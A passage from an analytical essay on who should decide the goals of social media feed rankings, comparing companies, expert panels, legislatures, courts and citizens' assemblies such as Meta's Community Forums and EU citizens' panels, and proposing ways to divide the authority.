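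Even that would be harder than it is for climate, because polarisation has no agreed unit of measurement as temperature does. Researchers define it in many ways, and choosing a definition is partly a decision about what matters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether social media causes polarisation, amplifies it or only makes it visible, and about whether it does harm. The IPIE has no member governments, which protects it from government pressure but also means that no government has promised to listen to it. It also cannot compel platforms to supply data.

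American social scientists lean to the left, so conservatives would have reason to distrust an expert panel that called a rightward shift in opinion a harm. The panel could reduce this problem by including researchers who expect opposite results and having them agree on the tests in advance, but it would still have no mandate to decide how much weight each metric gets.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people evidence and time to discuss it, then asks them for recommendations. Its members do not need to win votes or protect a product. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay about AI policy, argues that assemblies are well suited to choosing collective purposes and acceptable levels of risk, and separates that task from diagnosing a technical incident. The same division makes sense for feeds, because discussion alone cannot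 reveal how a ranking affects its users.

#### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the largest assemblies on platform policy. It calls them Community Forums, and Meta lists these:

| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate posts | 257 | 5 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 6,488 | 32 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | 1,545 | 4 |
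| October 2024 | How AI agents should treat users | 887 | 5 |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents | 503 | 2 |

Another forum in November 2025 covered AI wearables such as smart glasses, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), Meta's partner in the project. None of the six forums asked participants what a feed should be designed to achieve, but the two in 2022 asked when a platform should show people less of something.

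The climate forum asked what Meta should do about posts that may mislead people but contain no claim that fact-checkers can disprove. Participants could choose between informing users, reducing the posts' spread, banning them and doing nothing. According to BIT, a behavioural science consultancy that ran the forum with Meta, participants preferred informing users and generally opposed demotion because they thought it would reduce discussion of the topic. By contrast, *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that 63 per cent of participants in the forum on virtual reality wanted platforms to make private spaces with repeated bullying less visible, while only 43 per cent wanted to remove such spaces. People's views on demotion therefore seem to depend on what the platform would demote, and a single weight for "harmful content" would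 hide these differences.

Deliberation also changed participants' opinions. Over the weekend, support for making those spaces less visible rose by almost 10 points, and support for letting platform owners see video from them rose from 59 to 71 per cent. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) argues that public deliberation shapes values as well as recording them. If so, whoever writes the briefing materials has some influence over the result. An advisory committee vetted the materials for the virtual reality forum, and more than 80 per cent of participants considered the guide balanced, though they could hardly know what it left out.

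The forums have had modest effects on Meta's products. Meta says the forum on virtual reality directly influenced its decision to add "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. After the climate forum, Meta told BIT that it was using the lessons in several ongoing efforts, including a tool for finding trusted climate information. These efforts match what participants asked for, but the word "ongoing" suggests that Meta might have pursued some of them anyway.

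Meta also chooses the questions, looking for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. Its decision to end third-party fact-checking in the United States seems to meet all three conditions, but no forum on its list dealt with it. Critics call such exercises "citizenwashing" when a sponsor frames the question so that the public appears to approve what the sponsor already intended to do.

Competence was also a problem in the climate forum. BIT acknowledges that it told participants little about how well each option was likely to work, and that some had trouble telling false posts from merely misleading ones. Members of an assembly on ranking would need to know, for example, how little people's attitudes changed in experiments that demoted hostile posts.

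#### Public assemblies

Governments and charities have also asked citizens about social media. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, describes an assembly of 42 randomly selected Canadians who spent more than 40 hours considering false information and harmful speech online. They agreed on 43 recommendations, including a duty of care for platforms and a federal Digital Safety Commission to oversee them.

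In November 2026, about 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of work on democratic resilience. Their topics included safe social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that their 23 recommendations will inform the Commission's work but do not bind it.

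An earlier EU panel, on hatred, came closer to setting a goal for ranking. *21 ideas against hatred* reports that the panel proposed requiring platforms to adapt their algorithms to show a broader range of opinions. The panel wanted to stop a few opinions from dominating, a goal citizens can reasonably set. Whether a broader range would also reduce hatred is an empirical question, and the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues gives little reason to expect this, since people who saw fewer like-minded posts became no less polarised.

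None of these assemblies assigned weights to the goals of a recommender system. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes a more direct method. A representative sample of the public would score news stories for their civic value, and a recommender would use the scores to reorder the stories. The system could keep separate scores for people with different priorities instead of averaging everyone's scores. The paper acknowledges a possible bias, since respondents might give high scores to stories they feel they ought to value.

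### The same questions for every candidate

The ratings below are judgements, and a well-designed body could do better than its row suggests.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Accountability | Protection of dissent | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | High | From governments in part, but not from profit | To owners and advertisers | Depends on the owner | Global |
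| Users and third-party rankers | High on their own tastes, low on wider effects | High | Little for effects on others | High | Global if networks are open |
| Legislatures and regulators | Medium | From companies, but not always from the ruling party | Elections and courts | Weak without strong courts | One country, or the EU |
| Courts | High on rights, low on statistics | High | Reasons and appeals | High | One jurisdiction |
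| Expert panels | High on evidence, ordinary on values | Depends on funding and membership | Mostly to other experts | Medium | Global |
| Citizens' assemblies | Medium, with good briefing | Medium if a sponsor sets the question | Weak, as members go home | Medium | Possible, with few people from each country |

Accountability and reach are hard to combine. Voters can remove a national government, but its rules cover only part of a global network. A company can change every user's feed, but most of those users have no vote over what it does. Meta's forum included participants from 32 countries, but it could only advise Meta.

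Even assemblies can fail to protect dissent. A majority of ordinary people, like a government, can want less protest in their feeds because it is unpleasant to read about. An assembly should therefore publish minority opinions, and a court should be able to overrule it if its recommendations become law.

### Who could call these results harmful

The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made people slightly less polarised and their experiences slightly worse. Users can call the worse experiences a harm because they reported them themselves. A company can reject the rankings on commercial grounds without claiming to speak for anyone else. A court would find it hard to intervene, because a small average change does not show that any particular person was injured.

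A legislature could decide that the loss is worth accepting, as it does when it raises fuel prices to reduce air pollution. It would first need reason to think that polarisation harms people who did not choose it, and the experiments on democratic norms leave this in doubt. Experts could report both effects and their margins of error. An assembly seems the best candidate to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, provided its members learn how small both effects are.

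In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's algorithm moved people's policy views to the right. A progressive might call this manipulation, while a conservative might say that people were finally hearing arguments that news organisations had neglected. Calling the shift itself a harm requires deciding which opinions are better, and no candidate in the table has the authority to decide that for everybody. An order to reverse the shift would also treat the opinions of people with chronological feeds as correct, though a chronological feed is itself biased towards whoever posts most.

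A fair ground for complaint must apply equally if the next owner's algorithm moves people to the left. Deception meets this condition. If a company told users its feed was politically neutral while tuning it to favour one side, a court could act without judging anyone's opinions. The experiment does not show that X did this, because a ranking can favour one side's posts without anyone intending it.

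Another possible ground is that a feed makes people believe things that experts can show to be untrue. This does not fit this case well, because whether the investigations of Trump were acceptable and what to think of Zelensky are matters of opinion.

The most general reason for a legislature to intervene is that a single owner who can move the opinions of millions of people is a danger to democracy, whichever way he moves them. A legislature can reasonably want to limit that power. Without pushing opinions back towards where they were, it could require platforms to run such experiments regularly and publish the results, or make it easier to use other rankings.

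### Dividing the three jobs

Britain already divides the jobs in monetary policy. The government sets a target for inflation, a statistics office measures prices, and the Bank of England tries to meet the target. If inflation misses it by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter.

Under a similar plan for feeds, an assembly would recommend goals and weights, and a legislature would adopt or reject them and publish its reasons. An independent statistical body would measure the effects, using random samples of users and the long-term holdouts that platforms would have to keep. A regulator would judge compliance, and platforms could appeal to a court.

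The plan's first weakness is that the jobs of the statistical body and the assembly overlap. If the statistical body chooses to measure polarisation with a feeling thermometer, rather than by asking people whether their opponents should be allowed to vote, it has made part of the assembly's decision. It would have to take such choices back to the assembly, which may have dissolved by then. The plan is also slow, since platforms revise their ranking weights far more often than a legislature can vote. In the United States, courts would probably strike down binding weights for political content. And if France and Poland chose different weights, posts written to suit one country's feed would still circulate in the other's.

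Another plan would let each company choose its goals but require it to state publicly what its feed is for and how it trades one aim against another. Outside researchers would measure the results, and a regulator would penalise false statements rather than bad goals. This would respect editorial freedom, and it would have exposed the gap between what Facebook said about meaningful interactions and what its metric rewarded. But a company could choose goals that are vague or easy to meet. Compulsory disclosure may also face legal obstacles in America. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that parts of a California law requiring platforms to report on their content moderation probably violated the First Amendment.

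In a third plan, users choose between competing rankers, an expert body tests and labels them, and a regulator requires platforms to allow them on fair terms. The expert body could list each ranker's measured effects on its label without judging which ranker is best. However, a ranker needs access to the posts it ranks, including those that a user's friends meant only for her. People may also choose the feed with the angriest posts even when they understand its label.

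A country could divide this authority by subject. The legislature would set limits on what platforms show to children, companies would disclose and test the political effects of their rankings, and adults would settle matters of taste for themselves. Someone would then have to decide which category a video belongs in. Dieting advice, for example, is a matter of taste for most adults but dangerous to some. The platform may be the only party that can tell the two groups apart, and it would have to do so by guessing about users' health, which many users would not want.
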